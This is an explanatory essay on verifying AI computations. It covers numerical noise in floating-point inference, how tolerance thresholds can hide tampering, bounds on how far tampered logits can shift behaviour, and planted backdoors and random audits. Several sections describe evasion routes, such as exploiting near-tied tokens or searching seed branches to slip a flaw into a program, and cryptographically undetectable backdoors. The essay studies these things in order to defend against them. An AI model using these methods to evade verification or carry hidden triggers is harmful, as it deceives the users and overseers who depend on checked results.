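# How much tighter numerical tolerances protect AI models against tampering

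## Why verifiers accept small numerical differences

Verifying an AI computation means checking that the party that ran it, called the prover, used the model, inputs and procedure it declared. The party that checks is called the verifier. Verification is needed whenever one party owns the computers and another relies on the results. A business that rents access to a language model cannot see whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper one. Some networks split a large model across strangers' machines. States that agreed to limit AI development would want to check what runs in each other's data centers.

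A verifier's most direct check is to repeat the prover's computation. A trained model is a very large, fixed calculation. Its weights, the numbers set by training, turn an input into a long series of intermediate values, called activations, and finally into logits, which are scores for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model might produce next. A second computer given the same weights and input should reach the same numbers, but its results usually differ slightly. A verifier that required every bit to match would therefore often accuse honest provers.

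Most schemes therefore set a tolerance, the largest difference between claimed and recomputed values that the verifier accepts. Tampering, a deliberate departure from the declared model, inputs or procedure, can then pass this check if its numerical effect stays within the tolerance. How much protection a tighter tolerance adds depends first on what causes the differences that arise without tampering and how large they are.

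### Checking by recomputation

Inference, or running a trained model, is the simpler process to check. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the verifier feeds the prompt and the prover's finished answer through the model as one sequence and gets the logits and activations at every position together, instead of generating the answer again token by token. This often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as ordinary generation. It also keeps the comparison aligned, because the verifier's prediction for the 200th token is based on the prover's first 199 tokens, even where the verifier would have chosen different ones.

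Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the prover and verifier also share the seed of the random number generator. This makes generation nearly deterministic. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched between the two.

The verifier also does not have to recheck every record. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that if a fraction p of the prover's records are false and the verifier rechecks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 rechecks, a prover who misreports one record in a thousand has a 96% chance of being caught.

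The formula assumes that rechecking a false record always exposes it, but with a tolerance, a recheck may miss one. If a recheck exposes a false record only with probability d, the chance of exposing at least one falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^k. At d = 0.1, the same 3,200 rechecks give a 27% chance. If the tampering always fits inside the tolerance, d is zero and no number of rechecks will expose it.

Training takes longer to check because the weights change at every step. The verifier starts from a saved state of the model, repeats some steps and compares the outcome with the next saved state. *OPEN-1B* (2026) supplies software for auditing any step of its model's pretraining on ordinary processors and graphics chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that cuts both training and inference into blocks and records the state at each boundary, so that a client can redo a few blocks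 instead of the whole run.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. Bfloat16, a common format for language models, uses 16 bits, seven of which hold the binary digits after the first. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers, so 257 has to be rounded to 256 or 258.

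Suppose a chip has to add 256, 1 and 1. If it starts from the left, 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between the representable numbers 256 and 258. The standard rule rounds ties to the neighbor whose last bit is zero, which here is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258.

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Neither computer has made a mistake. Add 1 to 256 a thousand times in succession and the total never moves.

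Real chips reduce this effect. In the matrix multiplications that Cankaya reproduced, the hardware keeps the running total in a 32-bit format and rounds to bfloat16 only when it stores the result. The 32-bit format has 23 binary digits after the leading one, compared with seven in bfloat16, so the order of addition affects the total far less. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose sum depends on the order in bfloat16 but not in 32 bits.

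Even so, when a total lies close to the midpoint between two adjacent bfloat16 numbers, a tiny difference can change which one it rounds to. The two numbers differ by between 0.4% and 0.8% of the value, and the next layer of the model takes the rounded result as its input.

### What changes the order

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each output is a sum of products, often thousands of them. A graphics chip (GPU) divides these sums among its cores and combines the partial totals. The program that does this for one operation is called a kernel. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation, each fast for matrices of a certain shape.

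Batch size is one thing that alters the shape. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number varies from moment to moment. According to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a different batch can result in a different kernel, change the size of the tiles into which the kernel cuts the matrix, or split one sum across several groups of threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains that some cores would sit idle when the batch has few requests, so the kernel gives each of them part of a sum. This speeds up the computation but changes the order of addition.

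The order of the calculations varies with the load on the server, which a user cannot see. For matrices of a given shape, the order is fixed. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. This contradicts the common account, given by Yuan and colleagues among others, that the order varies because of how parallel threads are scheduled, which would make it a matter of chance.

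This correction matters for verification because it means that most honest noise has a cause someone could record. When Cankaya held constant the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size, repeated runs agreed in every bit, except in certain kernels for models with compressed integer weights, where cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The results depended on how many other requests were in the batch, but never on their content.

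A different chip can change the arithmetic itself as well as the choice of kernel. The matrix units in an A100, an NVIDIA data-center chip from 2020, add eight products at a time to a running total. Software cannot change that grouping, and other generations group differently. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials and square roots, with errors of up to two units in the last digit. *OPEN-1B* distinguishes determinism from reproducibility because a training run can repeat exactly on its own GPU and still disagree with the same run on another model of chip. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, no routine in cuDNN, the company's neural network library, guarantees identical bits across chip architectures. Even kernels that give the same answer at every batch size produce results that depend on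 the architecture, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

The effects of software updates are less predictable. On A100 chips, Cankaya found no difference between versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. But the activations differed by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1, apparently because the newer library chose different kernels.

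### How large honest noise is

A verifier who wants few false accusations cannot set the tolerance below these differences between faithful runs. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the differences on three recent open-weight language models of 27 to 31 billion parameters, running in bfloat16 on A100 and H100 chips. They compared the two chips' activations one fifth of the way through each model and expressed the size of the difference as a percentage of the size of the activations. The 90th percentile was 0.38% for Gemma, 0.46% for Qwen and 0.88% for Muse.

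With 32-bit arithmetic the noise is much smaller. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared individual operations across four types of GPU and found typical errors of about 0.000001 to 0.00001. These are average absolute errors per value, so they don't convert directly into the percentages above, but the gap is wide. *TAO* also found no steady growth in error from the first operations to the last. Cankaya, however, found that the difference between the two older CUDA versions built up through the layers, so a tolerance calibrated on a model's early layers may not suit its last ones.

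Small numerical noise can greatly change a model's output, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models under 12 setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They always took the highest-scoring token to avoid deliberate randomness. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of that model's answers diverged at some point across the setups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

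Runs usually diverge where the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. Thinking Machines Lab saw the same pattern when it asked a large model the same question about Richard Feynman a thousand times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

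Nearly every long answer can diverge even when over 98% of tokens match, as they did in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. If each token matched independently with probability 0.98, a complete answer of 300 tokens would match only about once in 400 attempts. A verifier therefore learns little from a mismatch between finished texts, but can count a flipped token as just one mismatch by scoring each token given the prover's own preceding text.

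### Where a tolerance applies

Stored weights are easy to verify because nobody has to recompute them, and copying a file involves no rounding. The verifier can ask for a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and accept only an exact match. In the scheme of Yao and colleagues, the model's owner publishes hashes of the weights in advance, arranged so that the owner can later prove that any single piece belongs to the full set of weights. Calculating the hashes takes little more work than reading the file.

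A hash shows which weights the prover committed to but not whether the prover used them, so the verifier still has to recompute something. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore uses hashes to confirm stored data and a numerical tolerance to confirm the computation.

A tolerance on weights matters mainly when the verifier recreates them by retraining the model. Training has more sources of noise than inference. Cankaya points to the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. Some widely used kernels for this stage add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, and each training step then builds on the rounding errors of the last.

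A model recomputes its activations and logits every time it runs, so verifiers always have to decide how much numerical difference to accept in them. An ordinary hash works only if both sides can reproduce every bit, because a difference in the last digit changes the hash as completely as a different model would. Verifiers need a summary that changes a little when the numbers change a little. Karvonen and colleagues multiply the activations by a random matrix known to both sides, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving distances. They then apply the tolerance threshold to the distance between the two sides' summaries.

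They also offer a check that in effect applies a tolerance to logits but needs only the prover's tokens, not its logits. The verifier computes its own logits, adds the random noise generated from the shared seed, and measures how far the prover's token falls below the verifier's top choice. This gap is zero when the tokens agree.

### False alarms and missed tampering

A verifier can raise a false alarm by rejecting an honest run, or miss tampering by accepting a dishonest one. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and less missed tampering, and raising it does the reverse. Shi and colleagues describe this in cryptographic terms as a conflict between completeness (honest work passes) and soundness (dishonest work fails), and observe that existing schemes usually favor completeness.

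If a verifier set the tolerance for Qwen at 0.46%, the 90th percentile of honest differences, it would reject about one honest run in ten. Even a 1% rate means a hundred false alarms in 10,000 honest checks. A false alarm can cost an honest prover money, because in the scheme of Yao and colleagues, a prover who loses a dispute forfeits a deposit. Yao and colleagues set their thresholds at three times the largest differences seen across chips during calibration. No false alarms occurred in 1,000 honest runs, even without the multiplication, which suggests that the safety margin was wider than those runs required.

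The threshold also depends on which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from A100 and H200 chips for one 30-billion-parameter model and set the false alarm rate at 1%. They then could not detect a small change to the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, with their standard score, even over 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

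Karvonen and colleagues also ran the unaltered model in a second legitimate software package. Its average score was 0.06, worse than the 0.05 of a copy whose weights had only four bits each. They left that package out of the honest pool, because with a threshold loose enough to accept it, the compressed copy would have been hard to catch. They leave the user to decide whether the package's differences are honest noise or a departure from the specification, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

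False alarms are easier to measure than missed tampering, which favors the tamperer. A verifier can estimate the false alarm rate by running honest computations and counting how many it rejects. The rate of missed tampering depends on how the prover tampers, so tests with careless errors or substitutes that use less compute may be a poor guide to how often the verifier would miss a change optimized to stay within the tolerance.

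### Two views of tighter tolerances

On one view, tightening the tolerance does little to limit a capable adversary. The verifier cannot set it below the numerical differences between honest runs without rejecting honest provers, and changes of that size may already be enough to do harm. Shi and colleagues found that changes no larger than the difference between two chips could stop a model from answering if an attacker optimized them, while random changes of the same size left its performance essentially intact. If the direction of a change matters so much more than its size, a tolerance limits the wrong quantity. Halving it might halve the size of the changes an attacker can make and still leave them large enough to do harm.

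The opposing view is that a smaller tolerance makes tampering harder and more expensive, even when it cannot prevent it. Yao and colleagues argue that the deviations their thresholds permit are small and "do not naturally compound", so an attacker would have to coordinate a great many of them to change a result. The added expense matters most when a prover cheats to save money. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider who serves a cheaper model but wants valid activation summaries must also run the proper model, and so loses the saving.

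This view also holds that accepting some noise gives provers plausible deniability, because a prover caught near the limit can pass off the difference as honest hardware noise. *EigenAI* (2026) contends that even one bit of unexplained drift undermines a verifier's ability to tell honest disagreement from dishonesty. Cankaya similarly argues that a prover who records the batch size and the other causes of rounding has no excuse left, so the check becomes pass or fail. Both arguments are for requiring an exact match. They support a merely tighter tolerance only to the extent that it shrinks the range of differences a prover could plausibly explain away.

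The two sides disagree partly because Yao and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, whereas Shi and colleagues used bfloat16. Numerical differences between honest runs are far larger in bfloat16, and so is the smallest workable tolerance. Both could be right about their own setting. They still disagree about how quickly an attacker's power falls as the tolerance shrinks, and whether it falls far enough before the verifier starts rejecting honest results.

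## What a limit on logit differences guarantees

Suppose every logit behind the prover's output lies within a tolerance ε of the verifier's value, for every token and any preceding text, and the prover draws each token at random from the resulting probabilities. Then a tamperer can change the chance of any given behavior only by an amount proportional to ε. However, provers can often avoid meeting one of these conditions.

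### From logits to probabilities

A language model converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a tamperer raises one token's logit by ε and lowers all the others by ε, that token's probability grows by a factor of at most e^(2ε), or roughly 1 + 2ε. At ε = 0.01, a token with a 50% chance can reach 50.5%, and one with a 1% chance can reach 1.02%.

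Over a 1,000-token answer, that worst case multiplies to e^(0.02) to the power of 1,000, or about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. But the probabilities of all the tokens must add up to one, so a tamperer who raises some has to lower others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence accounts for this by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each token's tampered and declared probabilities, weighted by how often the tampered model picks that token. Increases and decreases mostly cancel out in this average.

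Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, worked out how large this average can get. Their subject was differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, but the mechanism they analyzed picks among options with the same exponential formula as a language model. The logarithm of a token's ratio is the change in its logit, which lies between −ε and ε, plus a correction that is the same for every token. It therefore always falls within a range of width 2ε. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random quantities with a limited range, then caps the average at the square of the width divided by eight:

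divergence per token ≤ (2ε)² / 8 = ε² / 2

Harrison and Manurangsi (2025) have since derived a tight bound for the worst mechanism of this kind. The simpler one is enough here.

The divergences of successive tokens add up, so T tokens have a total of at most Tε²/2. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on probabilities, because no event's probability can differ between two models by more than the square root of half the divergence:

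change in the probability of any behavior ≤ ε√T / 2

A behavior can be any set of possible answers, such as all the programs that contain a certain security flaw. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the limit on the change in a behavior's probability is about 16 percentage points at ε = 0.01 and 1.6 points at ε = 0.001. The guarantee therefore tightens in direct proportion to the tolerance. It weakens more slowly with length, as an answer must be four times as long to double the limit.

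A tamperer could come close to this limit in an artificial case where every token is an even choice between two words and the tamperer always favors the first by the full amount. At ε = 0.01, this would raise the chance that the first word makes up most of 1,000 tokens from 50% to about 62%. The possible divergence is smaller in real text. For example, where one word has a 99% chance and one other word has the remaining 1%, the divergence is at most about 1/25 of the limit.

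Two common sampling settings change the result. A temperature below 1 magnifies differences between logits, so a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling ε. Many services also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, as Karvonen and colleagues did in their tests. A token near the cutoff can then be possible in one run and impossible in the other, so the ratio between its two probabilities has no limit and the formula no longer holds. The harm at any one step is still no greater than the total probability of the tokens near the cutoff.

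### Rare behaviors

A limit of 1.6 percentage points would be poor comfort if a behavior that should happen once in a million answers could happen 1.6% of the time. Fortunately, the analysis by Rogers and Steinke also limits how often the ratio between the two probabilities can be large, and from this follows a much stricter limit for rare behaviors. If the declared model shows a behavior with probability q, the tampered one shows it with a probability of at most

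exp(−(√ln(1/q) − √(Tε²/2))²)

as long as ln(1/q) is larger than Tε²/2. Over 1,000 tokens, a one-in-a-million behavior can rise to five in a million at ε = 0.01, and to 1.2 in a million at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.1, however, it can rise to 11%. The general limit fails completely there, since it allows a shift of 158 percentage points. So within a single factor of ten, a tolerance on logits goes from nearly worthless to strong.

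Verifiers tend to need a tolerance at the loose end of that range when models run in bfloat16 arithmetic. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on one GPU in several ways that should be mathematically identical, and measured how far rounding moved a rival token's logit relative to the leading token's. When the model processed several tokens per pass instead of one, the 99th percentile of this shift was 0.375, which means that at least one of the two logits changed by 0.19 or more. A verifier who set ε at 0.19 to allow for this would have no general guarantee left after about 110 tokens. A tolerance of 0.001 probably requires arithmetic closer to the 32-bit kind that Yao and colleagues used.

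### Near ties

Many users turn off random sampling so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. A small change in the logits then either leaves the chosen token the same or replaces it. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) proves that if no logit changes by more than ε, the text stays the same as long as the gap between the top two logits exceeds 2ε at every step. The gap must exceed 2ε because the top logit can fall by ε while the second rises by ε. Once one token differs, the two runs continue from different text, and the proof no longer covers the tokens that follow.

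The protection this gives depends on how common small gaps are. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, van den Bosch (2026) measured them in Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, running in the 16-bit format float16. The median gap was 3.0 logits, and only 1.1% of 30,000 positions had a gap of 0.023 or less. A tolerance of ε = 0.01 would therefore leave roughly one token in a hundred open to change. The measurements came from a test of speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens in one pass. Of 2,700 answers, 94% matched ordinary greedy decoding exactly, and the rest all first diverged at a gap of 0.023 or less.

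Bfloat16 leaves far more room for tampering. Khan and Kumar R compared 150 greedy outputs of up to 128 tokens with a token-by-token reference run. Checking four guessed tokens at a time changed 60% of the outputs, padding the prompt changed 68%, and batching four prompts together changed 69%. The logit gap was 0.375 or less at every first divergence, but it was also that small at 10.9% of all positions. Float16 keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16, which makes its steps eight times finer. This may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different models and chips.

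Sometimes the two leading logits are exactly equal. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 100 mathematics problems in both bfloat16 and float16. The outputs diverged on 59 problems, and on 30 of those the two leading logits were equal in bfloat16 at the point where the outputs diverged. Tightening the tolerance cannot protect such a token, because any difference above zero decides which token is chosen. The verifier needs a fixed rule for breaking ties as well as matching logits.

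A flipped token does not always matter. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that only 26% of a 3-billion-parameter model's programs were identical in the two formats, yet 98% gave the same test result. But on the mathematics problems, 19% of that model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that most of the likely alternative tokens change only the wording of a text, while a few "forking tokens" lead to a different outcome. Honest numerical noise affects both kinds at random, whereas a tamperer can wait for a forking token that is nearly tied with an alternative.

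The tamperer can still only choose tokens that score within 2ε of the best one at each step, so the result is always text that the declared model came very close to writing. If the model strongly prefers to refuse a request, a near tie between "cannot" and "can't" will not make it comply unless that choice leads, through further near ties, to one where refusing and complying are about equally likely.

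### Fixed seeds and what they leave open

A shared random seed makes sampling behave much like greedy decoding. Most inference software uses Gumbel-max sampling, which adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly its assigned probability. With a shared seed, the token can change only if the top two totals are nearly tied.

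The share of such tokens is easy to estimate. A token wins by more than 2ε only if it would still win after losing 2ε from its logit. At a temperature of 1, taking that much from a token with probability p lowers its chance of winning by about 2εp(1 − p). Adding this up over all tokens gives

share of tokens open to change ≈ 2ε(1 − Σp²)

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities, or the chance that two independent draws would pick the same token. With Σp² = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, about 10 tokens in 1,000 are open, close to the share in the greedy runs of Mistral-7B. The choice at each is also narrow. Karvonen and colleagues found that where the prover's and verifier's tokens could differ, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

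Even ten choices can give a tamperer many possible texts, because the options multiply. The earlier guarantee for sampled text assumed that the tamperer chose the logits without knowing the random draws. A prover who holds the seed knows every draw in advance, so it can follow both branches at each open token and keep the text it likes best. If every branch has near ties at the same rate, the average number of texts within reach grows by 1% with each token, reaching about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. A behavior found in one honest answer in a million could then appear in as many as 2% of answers, compared with five in a million for a tamperer who cannot look ahead.

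A tighter tolerance helps most here because the number of reachable texts grows exponentially with ε. At ε = 0.001, that number drops to fewer than three. The table gives figures for a 1,000-token answer at temperature 1, with Σp² = 0.5 in the last two columns.

| Tolerance ε | Largest shift in any behavior, without look-ahead | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million behavior, without look-ahead | Tokens open to change with a fixed seed | Average number of texts within reach |
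|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no limit | 11% | about 100 | about 10^41 |
| 0.01 | 16 points | 5 in a million | about 10 | about 21,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 points | 1.2 in a million | about 1 | about 3 |

Searching thousands of branches also takes a lot of computing. A provider who cheats to save money would have no reason to do it, but someone trying to slip a flaw into one important program might. If the verifier counts mismatched tokens as well as measuring each one, that person has to keep mismatches rare enough over many answers to avoid notice.

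If nobody checks the seed, the prover can run the declared model faithfully with one seed after another and submit the answer it prefers, without relying on near ties. A behavior with a one-in-a-thousand chance per run has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs, and every logit that produced it is correct. Having the user or the verifier choose the seed prevents this.

A verifier who compares only logits or activations, without checking how the tokens were generated from them, gives the prover even more freedom. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the prover could write any text, run the declared model over it and submit the resulting activations, which would match perfectly. The verifier would learn only that the model could have read the text, which is true of any text, so even a tolerance of zero would not detect text the model didn't generate.

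### Backdoors and inputs nobody checks

A limit on logit differences applies only to the inputs that the verifier recomputes. A tampered model may match the declared model on all of those inputs and behave differently on others. The extreme case is a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company could still sell applicants a slight change to their details, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

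Their most general method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The company adds a signature checker to the model. If part of an input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker replaces the model's answer with whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it does nothing. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered models differ would amount to forging a signature. This method works for any classifier if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and almost all of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

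This makes the tolerance irrelevant for a verifier who tests a model on chosen inputs. The original and backdoored models give the same answers on every input the verifier could find, so even an exact match on all of them does not rule out a backdoor.

That result concerns black-box testing, in which the verifier sees only inputs and outputs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that someone who can read the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because the signature checker is visible there. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also built backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. These apply only to two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a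 distribution that contains a secret pattern. For one kind of network, telling the patterned numbers from ordinary ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which newer encryption standards rely. For the other, it is as hard as sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in only a few of many variables.

Networks with a single hidden layer are much simpler than modern language models, and later work has only partly closed the gap. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The triggers succeeded more than 93% of the time on a standard set of images, and accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Their proof again assumes that the sparse-pattern problem is hard,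 and it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added. A verifier who holds a hash of the original weights could still catch the attacker.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) achieves a stronger kind of secrecy for networks of any depth. The weights of its clean and backdoored models follow nearly the same distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The construction requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also works differently, letting the key holder find very different inputs to which the model responds almost identically. The paper also reports that, in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can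 efficiently do better than the key holder.

The results for language models are weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a way to hide backdoors in them using program obfuscation, but it is far too inefficient to use, and even models without backdoors must contain obfuscated circuits. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, another construction for transformers prevents anyone without the key from triggering the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but doesn't fully hide its presence. Nobody has yet shown that an ordinary, efficiently trained language model can carry a backdoor provably invisible to someone who reads its weights. This is somewhat reassuring, but the black-box result already implies that a customer who can only send prompts can't detect a backdoor.

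Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, adding examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger. This method has a provable weakness. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognizing triggers enters only through the labels on those examples. The model then has to learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn it by repeating the same training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. However, the defender must first obtain real triggers, and the proof doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or tampers with the randomness of training.

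A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain that an attacker can defeat this by corrupting the answers throughout the neighborhood of a chosen input. They instead query the model at random points across the whole range of normal inputs, where most answers must be right if the model is accurate, and use those answers to reconstruct the one they need. This requires the true answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and no such pattern is known for open-ended text.

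### Auditing real traffic

A verifier has a better option than guessing triggers. For a backdoor to do harm, someone has to send the trigger, and it then becomes part of the model's traffic. Much as with Cankaya's random rechecks, if the verifier recomputes a random share s of all queries and the prover deviated from the declared model on n of them, the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^n

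At an audit rate of 1%, the chance of auditing at least one deviating query is 63% after 100 such queries and 95% after 300. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/s deviating queries, where s is the audit rate. Cryptography that hides the trigger doesn't help the attacker here, because the attacker's own query contains it. For the random-feature networks of Goldwasser and colleagues, one example could even reveal the whole scheme, because the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret to every input.

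The tolerance also matters little for this kind of tampering. In the Mistral-7B runs that van den Bosch measured, replacing a typical token would require moving at least one logit by 1.5, half the median gap between the top two. That is many times the bfloat16 noise in an untampered run, so even a loose check would detect it. If a recheck exposes subtler tampering only one time in ten, the 95% chance of detection after 300 queries falls to 26%. A tighter tolerance is useful to the extent that it makes exposure more likely.

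Auditing is weak against rare events. If a single triggered answer is enough to cause the damage, the verifier's chance of checking it is s, so a verifier who wants 95% confidence has to recompute 95% of the traffic. Karvonen and colleagues reason that a verifier can assess a provider's whole service with spot checks because systematic faults show up in any random sample, but triggered behavior is not systematic. The sample must also be truly random, so the prover has to commit to its answers before learning which ones the verifier will check, and must not be able to leave queries out of the record.

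An audit of this kind can't detect a backdoor in the declared model itself, because the prover and the verifier would run the same backdoored weights and get identical outputs. Only a check on how the weights were produced could catch it. Someone can hide a backdoor solely in the random numbers used for training, so Goldwasser and colleagues argue that such a check must cover those numbers too, for instance by having the verifier supply them or several independent servers generate them together.

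## What limits on weights and activations guarantee

A verifier who compares activations, or weights recreated by repeating the training, does not directly limit how far the logits can move. A small difference in the activations might barely affect the logits or might change them completely, depending on its size and, even more, on whether its many small parts push in the same direction.

### Coordinated changes and random rounding

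Each output of a matrix multiplication is a dot product, a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. Take a dot product with 4,096 terms, a common width for models with several billion parameters. Suppose the weights vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the inputs with a standard deviation of 1. About half the products are negative, so they largely cancel, and the result typically has a size of

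√4,096 × 0.02 × 1 = 1.28

Now let every weight change by up to one part in 256 (2^−8), the largest relative error from rounding a number to bfloat16. A tamperer can choose the sign of each change so that every product moves upward. Nothing cancels, so what counts is the average size of a product regardless of its sign. For bell-shaped distributions this is 0.02 × 2/π, or about 0.0127, and the result moves by

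4,096 × 0.0127 × 2^−8 ≈ 0.20

Rounding errors fall anywhere between the two extremes and are as likely to be negative as positive. Their typical size is 2^−8/√3, and they combine like the steps of a random walk:

√4,096 × 0.02 × 2^−8 / √3 ≈ 0.003

Under the same limit on each weight, tampering moves the result by 16% of its typical size, while rounding moves it by 0.2%. The effect of tampering is about 70 times as large here, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of terms, so it is larger in wider models.

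*Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives bounds on rounding error that also grow with the square root of the number of terms, whereas a worst-case bound grows with the number itself. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) describes a model by Higham and Mary that such results often use. The model treats rounding errors as independent and zero on average. Critics object that real rounding errors are not random, and sometimes the errors do all have the same sign, as when a chip repeatedly adds 1 to 256 in bfloat16.

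The tamperer above tuned the weights to one input. On an unrelated input, the same altered weights raise some products and lower others, so the result moves by only about 0.005. An input that partly resembles the first one shows part of the effect. A prover who alters activations can choose new changes for every input.

Coordinated changes also compound from layer to layer. Suppose 4,096 of these dot products form one layer, and their results feed a single dot product in the next. For one chosen input, the tamperer can push each first-layer result by 0.20 in whichever direction raises the final one. The final result then moves by about 13, although its typical size is only 1.6. Random rounding in both layers would move it by about 0.005. Real networks have nonlinear steps between layers and weights that are not random, so the exact figures won't apply to them, but the example shows that changing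 every weight by 0.4% can have a large effect.

A verifier who compared the activations between those two layers would notice the 16% shift. But a tamperer can still aim whatever difference the tolerance permits at a single dot product in the next layer. If the permitted difference is a fraction r of the size of the activations, it can change that one result by r × √4,096, or 64r, times its typical size. Shi and colleagues measured a difference of 0.46% between two chips for Qwen. A tolerance at that level would allow a change of 29%, and halving the tolerance would reduce this to 15%.

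### How differences grow through the layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, define it as the smallest number K for which changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most K times that amount. A layer has one such constant for changes in its inputs and another for changes in its weights. If the layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, then

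change from altering the input by d ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖d‖

change from altering the weights by E ≤ ‖E‖ × ‖x‖

where ‖d‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of those vectors, and ‖W‖ and ‖E‖ are the largest factors by which those matrices can stretch any vector. Large weights therefore make a layer sensitive to altered activations, and large activations make it sensitive to altered weights.

If activations differ by ε when they enter a layer with constant K₁, they differ by at most K₁ε when they leave it. The next layer can multiply that by K₂, and so on:

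change in the final output ≤ ε × K₁ × K₂ × … × Kₙ

Over 32 layers, constants of 1.5 can magnify the difference about 430,000 times, and constants of 1.05 at most 4.8 times. Suppose a verifier wants to keep the logits within 0.01 and counts the final step to the logits as one of the 32 layers. An activation tolerance of 0.002 is enough if the constants are 1.05. If they are 1.5, the tolerance has to be about 0.00000002, which is less than the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers near 1, so activations near 1 would have to match exactly.

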